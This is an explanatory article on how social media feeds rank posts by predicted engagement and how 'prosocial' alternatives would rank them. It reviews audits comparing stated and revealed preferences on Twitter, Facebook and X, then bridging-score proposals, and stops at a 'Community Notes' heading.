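# Prosocial ranking: recommender systems that learn from what people say they want

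## What does a social media feed optimise today?

A social media feed is a list of posts that a recommender system, a program that picks items for each user from a stock too large to browse, puts in order when a person opens the app. On most large platforms, the order depends mainly on predicted engagement, where engagement means actions such as clicking, liking, commenting on or sharing an item, or spending time watching it. Engagement-based ranking puts first the items that the system expects to draw the most engagement from that user. The older reverse-chronological timeline shows the newest posts from followed accounts and involves no prediction. Instagram and Twitter switched from chronological order or some other rule to predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues,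 2024).

Prosocial ranking is an alternative that also orders posts by what people say they value, or by how posts affect relations between groups. Much of the interest in it comes from a worry that selecting posts for engagement may also favour sensational and polarizing ones, which *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes. Both kinds of feed can use the same underlying system, and they differ mostly in what it rewards at the last step.

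### The path of a post

No platform can run its best model on every post for every visit. Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of possible items, and Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) presents ranking in several stages as the way to choose among them in real time. Methods that need little computation first narrow the items to a manageable number of candidates, which are then scored by models that need more.

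X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code and a description of its For You feed that show how a post moves through these stages. X released the code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and extended it on May 15. When a user opens the feed, the system first fetches that user's recent engagements and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search across everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each post. The search keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

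Next the system looks up the text, media and author of each candidate and removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, the user's own posts and anything from a blocked or muted account. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's engagement history and the remaining candidates to estimate the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on a post. Eleven of these are liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, clicking on a profile, viewing a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling (staying on the post) and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post.

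A formula turns the fifteen probabilities into one score. Candidate posts cannot influence one another inside the transformer, so the model's predictions for a post do not depend on the other posts in the batch. The system then lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and checks a final time for deleted posts, spam and violence. A separate module places the advertisements.

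Facebook works in much the same way. For suggested posts from accounts a user may not follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated on June 24, 2026, lists four steps: gather the available posts, consider signals about them, make predictions, and rank the posts. The predictions include how long a person will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it, join a group or click the "X" on the post. For posts from friends, groups and followed pages, Meta's *Ranking and content* lists more than 100 prediction models and thousands of signals. Instagram's algorithm includes over 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025).

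All these models learn mostly from past behaviour. In many cases, according to Cunningham (2023) in *Ranking by engagement*, the best predictors are how often the user has engaged with similar posts and how often other users have engaged with this one. Meta's list supports this. Its inputs for predicting a like include the likes a user gave to posts on a topic in the last 30 days and to the same author in the last three months. X says that it has removed every such hand-built input and lets the transformer learn the patterns. This is a real difference in engineering, but the transformer still learns from a record of behaviour.

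### The ranking function

The formula that combines predictions about an item into the score that decides its place is the ranking function. X writes its own as

Final Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

where P(action) is the predicted probability of an action and Σ means that the products for all the actions are added together. The weights work as exchange rates. If a click has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10, the platform treats one expected reply as worth ten expected clicks.

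In an example with invented numbers, a user has a 0.10 probability of clicking on post A and a 0.05 probability of replying to it. For post B, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.01. The platform gives clicks a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. It also predicts how the user would answer if asked whether each post was worth their time, on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes). The predicted answer is −0.2 for A and +0.6 for B.

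| | P(click) | P(reply) | Predicted survey answer | Score with survey weight 0 | Score with survey weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.10 + 0.50 = **0.60** | 0.60 − 0.20 = **0.40** |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.01 | +0.6 | 0.06 + 0.10 = **0.16** | 0.16 + 0.60 = **0.76** |

When the survey has a weight of 0, A wins easily, and most of its score comes from a reply that has only a one in twenty chance of happening. B overtakes A when the survey weight passes 0.55, so B wins at a weight of 1. No choice of positive weights on clicks and replies alone could put B first, because A leads on both. Someone who thinks B is the better post for this user therefore has to bring in a different kind of information.

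Weights can also be negative. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports to push down posts the user would probably dislike. In the example, a 0.01 probability of a report with a weight of −50 would lower post A's score by 0.50 points, as much as its replies had added. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that an earlier formula, published before Twitter became X, also weighted predicted negative feedback heavily. It warns that platforms change their weights frequently.

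X's current description gives the form of the sum and the signs of some weights, but no values. Outsiders can therefore tell that a reply and a report have opposite effects on a post's ranking, but not how many replies outweigh one report. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubts, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that publishing part of the code will bring much clarity, partly because the Grok model's role in ordering posts remains unclear.

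Cunningham and colleagues write that the core of a real ranking function is typically a linear combination like the one above, but that the full version often has hundreds of further terms, or weights that change with the context. In 2021, for example, Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. If A and B were both political, the reply weight would be zero under the same rule, and A would still lead, but only by 0.10 to 0.06.

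Many platforms would like to find the weights that bring users back most often over the long run, but how to do so is an unsolved problem. Experiments require many large, long-running trials, so a company can test only a small share of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because users and sessions differ in ways the data do not capture. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best practice, so the people who run the feed rely a good deal on their own judgement.

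### Six kinds of signal

Much of what outsiders know about this judgement comes from the same paper. It grew out of a daylong workshop of 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers had drafted 20 propositions, which the participants discussed and refined for eight hours, looking for consensus. A journal version, *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, appeared in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

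A drawback of the format is that many statements in the paper rest on what an unnamed platform reported in the room. Much of the public evidence beside them comes from leaked Facebook documents. The authors were also not neutral about the outcome. They believe that signals other than engagement have "much unrealized potential", and two of them, Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, discussed the case for such signals with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Still, the paper's vocabulary is useful even to readers who disagree with its conclusions. It sorts the measures platforms use into six kinds.

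| Signal | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Retention | How often users choose to come back to the platform | Daily or monthly active users, sessions |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that is the same whoever views it and that marks the item as better or worse | Informativeness, toxicity or spam score |
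| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience, attitude or opinion | Satisfaction with the platform, well-being |
| User control | A setting or button by which a user directly changes what the system ranks or shows | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" |

Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement, although it resembles a control in that the user presses a button and the feed may change as a result. They classify it this way because other users can see it and because it does not directly control what the feed shows. Item-level surveys differ from engagement and controls in who responds. Platforms typically survey a random sample of users and views, whereas a small share of users accounts for most engagement, and some people use controls far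 more than others.

By the workshop's definitions, ten of the fifteen actions X predicts are engagement and five are user controls: following, marking "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. X calls all fifteen engagement. Because the ranking function uses predictions of the user controls, the system lowers a post when the user seems likely to mute its author, before the user has done so. None of the fifteen is an answer to a survey.

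Facebook uses surveys to help rank posts from friends, groups and followed pages. It can ask only a few people whether a few posts were worth their time, so a model predicts everyone else's answers. Meta groups its prediction models by how well they indicate that a post is valuable, and this one is in the group below the most heavily used models, which mostly predict clicks, shares, reactions and viewing time.

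### Four levels of objective

To say that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous, since a company pursues different measures at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

- A topline objective is an aggregate goal for a team or the whole company, such as daily active users, revenue or a low share of views going to posts that break the rules.
- A holdback objective is a team's goal over six to twelve months. The team measures it by comparing users who received its new features with a group that did not.
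- A launch objective is the measure that informs the decision whether to release a feature, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks.
- A value function objective is a quantity inside the ranking function itself, such as the predicted probability of a click.

Most feeds' ranking functions optimise predicted engagement, with corrections for quality and sometimes for survey answers. In Cunningham's account, however, company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more of it. Platforms rank by engagement because doing so brings people back more than a chronological feed does, and because engagement is much easier to work with. A platform can directly observe whether someone clicked on a post, but can only infer from experiments how much that post contributed to the person's return next month. Individual teams often receive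 short-term engagement targets because retention is so hard to attribute.

Writers with long experience inside platforms have used this complexity to defend the companies. In Lawfare, one such group argues that focusing only on engagement misses how recommender systems work, and that a company that wants its platform to last must also think about the platform's health. This is a fair description of motives, but the worry about feeds remains, because a company's leaders can sincerely want long-run health while the formula that orders the posts consists mainly of predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. Retention is also a measure of behaviour, and a person may return every day to something they would rather use less.

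### Revealed preference, stated preference and endorsement

Engagement-based ranking relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for clicks, shares and likes. Meta uses similar reasoning when it says that sharing a post can indicate that the user found it valuable. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a setting or their own words. The two can differ. Milli and colleagues found that engagement-based ranking on Twitter amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

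An endorsement is a person's judgement, on reflection or some time later, that an item was worth seeing, which makes it narrower than a stated preference. "Show me less football" is a stated preference about future posts and doesn't endorse any item. An answer to "was this worth your time?" is closer to an endorsement, although someone who taps "yes" while scrolling has not reflected for long. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative, according to the user's state of mind when giving them. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, describes the impulsive end as the "car crash we can't look away from" and contrasts it with what people say when asked after they have looked.

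The word "prosocial" has two meanings in this field. It can describe a feed that serves a person's own considered wishes, for which endorsements are the natural evidence, or a feed that improves relations in society. Stray and colleagues use the second meaning. They take the word from social psychology, where it refers to behaviour intended to benefit others and strengthen relationships, such as cooperation and mutual aid, and apply it to algorithms that reduce misperceptions between groups.

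The ranking function can reflect either meaning, with a different term for each. A feed that serves considered wishes might add a predicted survey answer, which varies from user to user, as in the example of A and B. A feed that aims at better relations might add a quality metric that is the same for every viewer. Stray and colleagues, for example, tested an algorithm that reordered posts by their average score for attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The two terms may favour different posts. Suppose that post B, with its predicted answer of +0.6, is a scornful attack on the political party this user opposes, and that the user, asked a week later, is still glad to have read it. The survey term would move the post up, and the quality metric would move it down.

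## Do people want the posts they click on?

People mostly say they do. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts that the engagement-based timeline had picked for them. Users said they wanted to see more posts like the ones they were shown in about 65% of cases, and rejected about 13% of the posts. But they gave nearly the same answers about a chronological timeline, and they preferred the chronological one for posts about politics. By their own account, then, ranking posts by predicted engagement added very little to what users already got from choosing whom to follow.

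### The Twitter audit

A person who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any system, so a study of ranking has to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of whom people follow. Milli and colleagues did this by collecting two sets of posts for each participant at the same moment. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts on their engagement-based timeline, while an overlay kept them from reading the posts early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each participant followed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both sets, so each participant judged about eighteen different posts, shown in random order.

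For each post, survey participants reported which emotions the author was expressing, how the post made them feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also reported its political leaning, any hostility towards the left or the right, and how it changed their feelings about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it on Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Between February 11 and 27, 806 people completed the study a total of 1,730 times. Each person could take part once in each of four periods.

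The researchers calculated the effect of the algorithm on each outcome as

Effect = average over users of (mean answer for engagement posts − mean answer for chronological posts) ÷ SD

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of users' averages for their chronological posts. An effect of 0.5 SD is therefore half as large as the typical distance between one user's chronological feed and the average user's.

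Engagement ranking had its largest effect on anger, raising the anger that authors expressed by 0.47 SD. Readers saw at least slight anger in 26% of the engagement posts and 18% of the chronological ones. Among political posts, they saw it in 62% and 52%. Engagement posts were also more partisan, meaning further from the political centre, and contained more out-group animosity, which is hostility towards the opposing political side (0.24 SD each). After reading them, participants felt worse about the opposing side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). They also felt happier (0.12 SD), as the team had predicted, but angrier (0.27 SD), when the team had predicted they would feel less angry.

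Readers may misjudge how angry an author is, especially one they disagree with. To check for this, the team asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the posts and got usable labels for 24,998 of 28,301. The effects were similar, at 0.55 SD for anger and 0.25 SD for out-group animosity.

The answers about what people wanted to see were much less dramatic.

| | Chronological | Engagement-based |
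|---|---|---|
| All posts: "yes" | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: "no" | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: "yes" | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: "no" | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The difference was 0.06 SD in the algorithm's favour over all posts and 0.18 SD against it over political posts. People still wanted more than half of the political posts that the algorithm chose. The comparison doesn't show what they disliked about the rest, because the algorithm's political posts were both angrier and more often from the other side. For left-leaning users, who made up about three quarters of the sample, the algorithm raised the share of right-leaning political posts from 8% to 16%.

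The audit is also limited because Milli and colleagues did not record what participants clicked on. They infer that the engagement timeline matched revealed preferences because Twitter built it to predict engagement, and because Twitter's internal experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with it than with the chronological timeline. This inference is reasonable for users on average, but it cannot show that a given person clicked on the posts they later rejected.

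There are other reasons for caution. The participants were paid online workers, younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The audit also took place in February 2023, when the news outlet Platformer alleged that Twitter had altered its code to boost posts by its owner, Elon Musk, which he denied. His posts appeared 1,387 times in the engagement timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. If the allegation was right, the audit measured the effects of that boost as well as those of ranking by predicted engagement. Milli and colleagues published the final version in March 2025, but its results describe the feed as it was in 2023.

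### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They took the eighteen or so posts that each person had judged, ranked them by that person's answers to the last question, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Nobody used this feed, so the researchers calculated its effects from the answers they already had. They treat the analysis as exploratory because they had not preregistered it.

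With only three possible answers, many posts tied. People said "yes" to about eleven out of eighteen posts. A typical participant's simulated timeline was therefore close to a random draw from the posts they had approved, and its main effect was to leave out the other seven.

The researchers also tested a second version that subtracted half a point from any post with out-group animosity. The table shows how much each timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

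| Outcome | Engagement-based | Stated preference | Stated preference, animosity breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feelings about the reader's out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger, partisanship and animosity that engagement ranking had added, although the chronological timeline still had slightly less of all three. But the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping posts by the reader's political out-group, and the fall in animosity from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, at 34% of political posts in the engagement timeline and 33% in the simulated stated-preference timeline. Milli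 and colleagues also did not find a significant difference between these two timelines in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

Here the two meanings of "prosocial" conflict in real data. People got more of what they said they wanted, and part of what they wanted was to read attacks on their opponents but not the replies.

The second version partly resolves the conflict. Under its rule, a hostile post that the reader wanted scores 0.5, which is still higher than a post that left the reader indifferent, so the penalty only affects the order of posts that drew the same answer. This version cut the share of political posts attacking the reader's out-group to 17%, while the average answer about wanting such posts was practically unchanged, at 0.896 against 0.892. The drop in animosity was bound to happen, since the same labels were used to rank the posts and to measure the result. But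 the researchers could not have known in advance that people had approved enough other posts for half of the attacks to be dropped without lowering the average answer.

Reducing hostility lowered satisfaction only a little, partly because the satisfaction scale was crude. A platform that predicts satisfaction to several decimal places would find few exact ties, and would have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up for less hostility. But it could also choose from thousands of posts rather than eighteen. Milli and colleagues stress that their pool was limited. About half of it came from engagement ranking, so it may have held few civil posts from the other side, and readers who rejected the ones on offer might have accepted better ones.

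### Facebook friends of another race or religion

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on Facebook, where people's stated preferences favoured their own group less than the feed did. The groups studied were racial and religious rather than political.

Their theory starts from a distinction in psychology between quick, automatic choices and slow, deliberate ones. People tend to favour their own group more when they choose in haste. Agan and colleagues write the chance of a click roughly as

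P(click) = logit⁻¹[u × (1 − b × g)]

where u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, b is the strength of the bias, and logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Suppose that u is 1. A post by someone from the user's own group then has a 73% chance of a click. An equally valued post by someone from another group has a 71% chance if the user takes their time and b is 0.1, but only 62% if the user is in a hurry and b is 0.5. (These values of b are invented.) A system that learns from hurried clicks will read the lower figure as a lack of interest, and will rank such posts lower for everyone who resembles this user.

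To test the effect of haste, the researchers asked 981 people to choose films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. People who had fifteen minutes chose films recommended by their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than films recommended by other people. When people had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, the difference was 3.1 points. The result did not replicate in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the differences were 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Ranking models trained on the rushed choices favoured the user's own group more in both experiments, but only the first experiment gave direct evidence that haste changes people's choices.

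For the Facebook audit, 662 users in the United States shared their screens with an interviewer on a video call. They looked at the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated those from people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see), while the interviewer noted each author's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The team repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a difference of 1.11 places. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from slower decisions, showed no detectable bias in either country.

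A gap of about one place in 60 is small. The contrast looks larger in a subgroup of 104 American users for whom interviewers also recorded recent activity. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the ten the user had most recently reacted to or commented on. A feed of the most-wanted posts would have contained fewer posts by people of the user's own race, but Agan and colleagues did not build one. The 44.7% figure comes from posts that Facebook had already selected.

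Milli and colleagues suggest that the two audits disagree because people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate. Someone who doesn't want to avoid friends of another race may be quite sure they don't want to hear from the other party. On this view, a survey removes the racial bias that came from haste but not the political bias that people still endorse after thinking about it.

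The posts differed as well. Agan and colleagues sorted posts by who wrote them, so a post could be a friend's holiday photo that had nothing to do with race. Milli and colleagues sorted political posts by what they said, and 44% of those in the engagement timeline expressed hostility towards one side or the other. A reader who rejects an insult may be objecting to the insult rather than to the group it comes from. The Facebook users had also chosen the friends whose posts they rated, whereas 43% of the posts in Twitter's engagement timeline came from accounts the reader did not follow. No study has yet tested racial and political groups in the same way on the same platform, so these explanations remain guesses.

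### Likes, reposts and replies on X in 2024

A newer audit includes actual behaviour and suggests that some kinds of engagement reflect people's wishes better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants rated their personal values on a standard psychological list of 19, such as caring, tradition and security, but were not asked whether they wanted particular posts. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed, and the researchers then looked at which posts from followed accounts the For You feed was more likely to promote.

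The researchers compared rankings of the 19 values using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). People's own values agreed moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30) but disagreed slightly with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The disagreement with the algorithm was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was still negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

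The pattern in users' own actions may explain why. The first row below compares users' stated values with the values in posts they liked, the second with posts they reposted, and the third with posts they replied to.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but they often replied to argue. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the system counts the replies as interest and shows them more of those posts, and they reply again.

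This is plausible, and it would help explain why Twitter's algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts that left-leaning users saw in 2023. But nobody has tested the loop by experiment, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Their data on behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% were replies, so the figures for replies rest on few cases. A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence that a person doesn't want a post than the person rejecting it. Someone who ranks caring above security may still have good reason to want news about a burglary nearby.

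### High-quality news and what should spread

People may also want better information than they click on. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied this among 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in October and December 2024 (*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 2026). Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The types included trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets, fact-checks and conspiracy theories, and partisan and scientific pages. The researchers judged the quality of news sources by their ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores reliability.

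Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but did not engage with them more than with the low-quality ones. This does not show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded four people who had none. They also defined the gap loosely, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that type of content one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give most of them one coin each, and so could qualify without a strong preference. Only the feed had a time limit, so haste probably explains part of the gap, but the study's design created that haste.

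In interviews, 20 participants each arranged up to 15 posts for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. They then compared their feed with one ordered by the posts' original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ordered feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they placed trustworthy sources much nearer the top. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a guiding value, and five mentioned entertainment.

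When asked about the gap, participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said that controversy attracts engagement, that platforms earn money from it, and that the most opinionated users are the most active, so the algorithm amplifies them. One recalled liking a conspiracy theory post once and then seeing many similar ones. These explanations may well be right about real feeds, but they explain less about the experiment, where participants engaged with posts of a kind they said they didn't want even though no algorithm had adapted the eight posts to anyone.

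Four participants arranged the posts much as an engagement-based system would. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company that needs to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. Stating a preference for quality does not help people like them unless the system can identify reliable outlets for them.

The feeds that participants built contained about as much political variety as the engagement-based one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences need not produce echo chambers. The comparison with Twitter is loose because participants were deciding what a fictional user should see, whereas Milli and colleagues had asked people what they wanted to see themselves. Several participants included opposing views because they thought these would be good for the fictional user. Kim and colleagues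 had also deliberately mixed the political views in the pool.

As Milli and colleagues summarise it, a survey by Rathje, Robertson and others, *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2024), found that US adults believe platforms amplify negative, emotionally charged and hostile content but should not. Milli and colleagues suggest that this view may explain why their own participants were dissatisfied with the political posts. It fits only in part, since those participants still wanted many of the attacks on the other side, and a person can object to platforms amplifying divisive content in general while enjoying a particular example.

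### Do people say what they want, or what they think they should want?

A sceptic could explain all these results by saying that people click on what they really want and tell researchers what sounds respectable. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. If it explains the gap between clicks and survey answers, a feed built on surveys would show users what they want others to think they like.

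Agan and colleagues raise the objection and give three replies. First, they did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. Second, to hide a racial preference, a participant would have had to keep a running count of their ratings across dozens of posts. Third, a wish to look unprejudiced should also have distorted the ratings of suggested friends, but the researchers found no gap there. The first two replies are fairly strong. The third is weaker because the interviewers asked how familiar each suggested friend was, and an honest answer to that question would not be embarrassing. By contrast, participants gave their News Feed ratings aloud to an interviewer who was watching the screen.

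The Twitter audit had no interviewer, but the order of its questions could have influenced the answers. Before participants said whether they wanted a post, they judged how angry it was. If it was political, they also said whether it attacked anyone and how it made them feel about each side. Someone who has just labelled a post as hostile may hesitate to say they want it. This could have lowered the ratings of the algorithm's political posts in particular, since more of them were hostile.

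Participants in Milli and colleagues' survey rejected hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side. People who only wanted to look good would presumably have rejected it whichever side it targeted, so the answers seem to have been at least partly candid. That makes the survey more believable as a record of what people want, but less attractive as a way to improve relations between groups.

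Social pressure may well also differ between the two audits. In the United States, it is more acceptable to say you don't want to hear from the other party than to say that about another race. If so, part of the difference between the Facebook and Twitter results could come from what people were willing to admit.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure on participants to defend their own habits by having them choose for a fictional user. This makes it easier to be honest about one's tastes, but it also changes the question to what is good for people. A sincere answer to that question can still be a poor guide to what the same person would enjoy reading.

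## What do the proposals for prosocial feeds ask for?

Two detailed proposals would replace predicted engagement with different goals, which correspond to the two meanings of "prosocial". *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feed that helps communities understand themselves and one another. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a feed that people would still be happy, weeks later, to have viewed. Both are designs rather than working products.

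Both proposals also go beyond the usual work of trust and safety teams, who mostly look for harmful posts and malicious users. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) says prosocial design focuses on users who act in good faith and tries to create conditions in which they treat each other better. Its goals can include fostering understanding and empowering communities. The chapter also describes the field as new and its principles as unsettled, so neither proposal is an agreed standard.

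### Three problems and three remedies

*Prosocial Media* has six authors, including the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Microsoft Research lists the paper under another title, *Community by Design* (Thorburn, Keulenaar and colleagues). The abstract there describes the same platform but omits two references to a "formalization" of the social fabric, the web of ties between people and groups. The new wording suits the proposal better, because Weyl and colleagues say they did not try to build a fully consistent mathematical model.

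According to the proposal, platforms use detailed data about social ties to choose posts but hide that information from users. Someone who sees a viral post can easily believe that most people agree with it, when only a narrow group does. The proposal lists three such problems, with a remedy for each.

| Problem | What it means | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | People misjudge what others think | Label posts with the communities that accept them or disagree about them |
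| Fragmentation | People sort into groups that dislike or never meet each other | Rank posts to bring out what communities share and to give each a fair share of attention |
| Entrenchment | People rarely work across divides, and few new communities form | Help people form communities that cut across divides, and give platforms a financial reason to support them |

The labels rely on the idea of common knowledge, which the philosopher David Lewis and the game theorist Robert Aumann developed. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose most residents of a town want a new bus lane, but each believes the others oppose it, so nobody speaks up. If they all see a post labelled as something the town agrees on, and know that their neighbours see it too, they can act together.

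Weyl and colleagues also assume that disagreement weakens common belief. On this assumption, a community holds a claim less firmly when half its members fully believe it and half reject it than when everyone half believes it. A feed that aims at common understanding should therefore look for posts whose support is spread evenly across the community.

The proposed changes to ranking draw on the Hutchins Commission, which set out standards for the American press in 1947. The commission said the press should separate news from opinion, treat as news what a diverse society can agree on, and cover divisive opinions with balance. Bridging applies the commission's idea of news to a feed by favouring content approved by people who usually disagree. Balancing applies its idea of how to cover opinion by giving each relevant group's views a fair share of attention.

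### Finding the communities

The proposed platform first has to work out which communities exist. Some people declare their membership by naming an employer, a language or a religion. For others, the platform can infer membership from whom they follow, which posts they like or reject, what they watch and their comments.

Weyl and colleagues need clustering methods that let communities overlap, because they follow the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that people get much of their identity from the particular mix of groups they belong to. Fuzzy c-means, for example, gives each person a degree of membership in several clusters. The common k-means method would fit the proposal badly because it puts each person in only one community. It treats a person's likes and dislikes as a point in space and assigns the person to the nearest cluster. In Weyl and colleagues' model, every overlap that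 contains people also counts as a community, so Boston and Sikhism together produce a community of Boston Sikhs.

A cluster becomes an active community only when enough of its members opt in and the platform accepts someone as its legitimate administrator. A company can represent its employees, and a government's communications office would naturally represent a city or country. A protest movement such as #MeToo has no obvious representative, so it would stay on a register until someone claimed it. Members could vote to replace an administrator, but only by a margin large enough to deter short-lived campaigns.

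These rules give the platform and the administrators a good deal of power. In a country where the government already controls the press, the government's communications office would become the paying representative of the national community. The office could buy more attention for posts that the platform scores highly, and it would decide which advertisers reach the community. It could not pick individual posts itself, and members could leave.

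Inferring which communities people belong to also raises privacy problems, because some of the most important communities are religious or ethnic, and many laws protect data about religion and ethnicity. Weyl and colleagues believe that consent, transparency and privacy safeguards would satisfy the law, but they want a fuller legal assessment of any system put into practice.

### Scoring agreement across groups

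Within each community, the platform looks for the two to seven subgroups that matter most, such as the main political camps in a country. It then gives each post a bridging score, which is high when these subgroups agree about the post, and a second score for how typical the post is of some subgroups and not others.

Weyl and colleagues describe several existing formulas for the bridging score without settling on one. Polis, an online discussion tool that Taiwan has used to find compromises on contested laws, multiplies together a statement's support in each group. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, uses square roots so that each extra supporter from the same group counts for less than the one before. The table applies these ideas to four invented posts and two groups of equal size.

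| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 90% | 20% | **55%** | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| Post D | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | **0.275** | **1.45** |
| Post E | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.095 | 1.29 |
| Post F | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 1.26 |

C beats D on the average because its support in group 1 is so high. D wins on the product because low approval in either group pulls the result down. If group 1 had four times as many members as group 2, C's lead on the average would grow, with 76% approval overall to D's 54%, but the products would stay the same. Using the product therefore stops a large group from deciding the result on its own.

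Posts E and F show a drawback of bridging. Suppose that E reports real misconduct by a politician whom group 2 supports, and F is a pleasant remark that fewer than half of either group cares for. The product puts F above E, so a true post ranks below a dull one because group 2 doesn't want to hear it. With square roots, E ranks slightly higher than F. So how far bridging demotes unpopular truths depends on a formula that the proposal leaves open, and Weyl and colleagues themselves call the Polis formula largely ad hoc.

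No formula of this kind can solve the problem completely, because approval rates don't show whether a post is true. E would have the same approval rates if it were a lie that flattered group 1, so bridging would keep it from group 2 whether it was true or false.

### Community Notes

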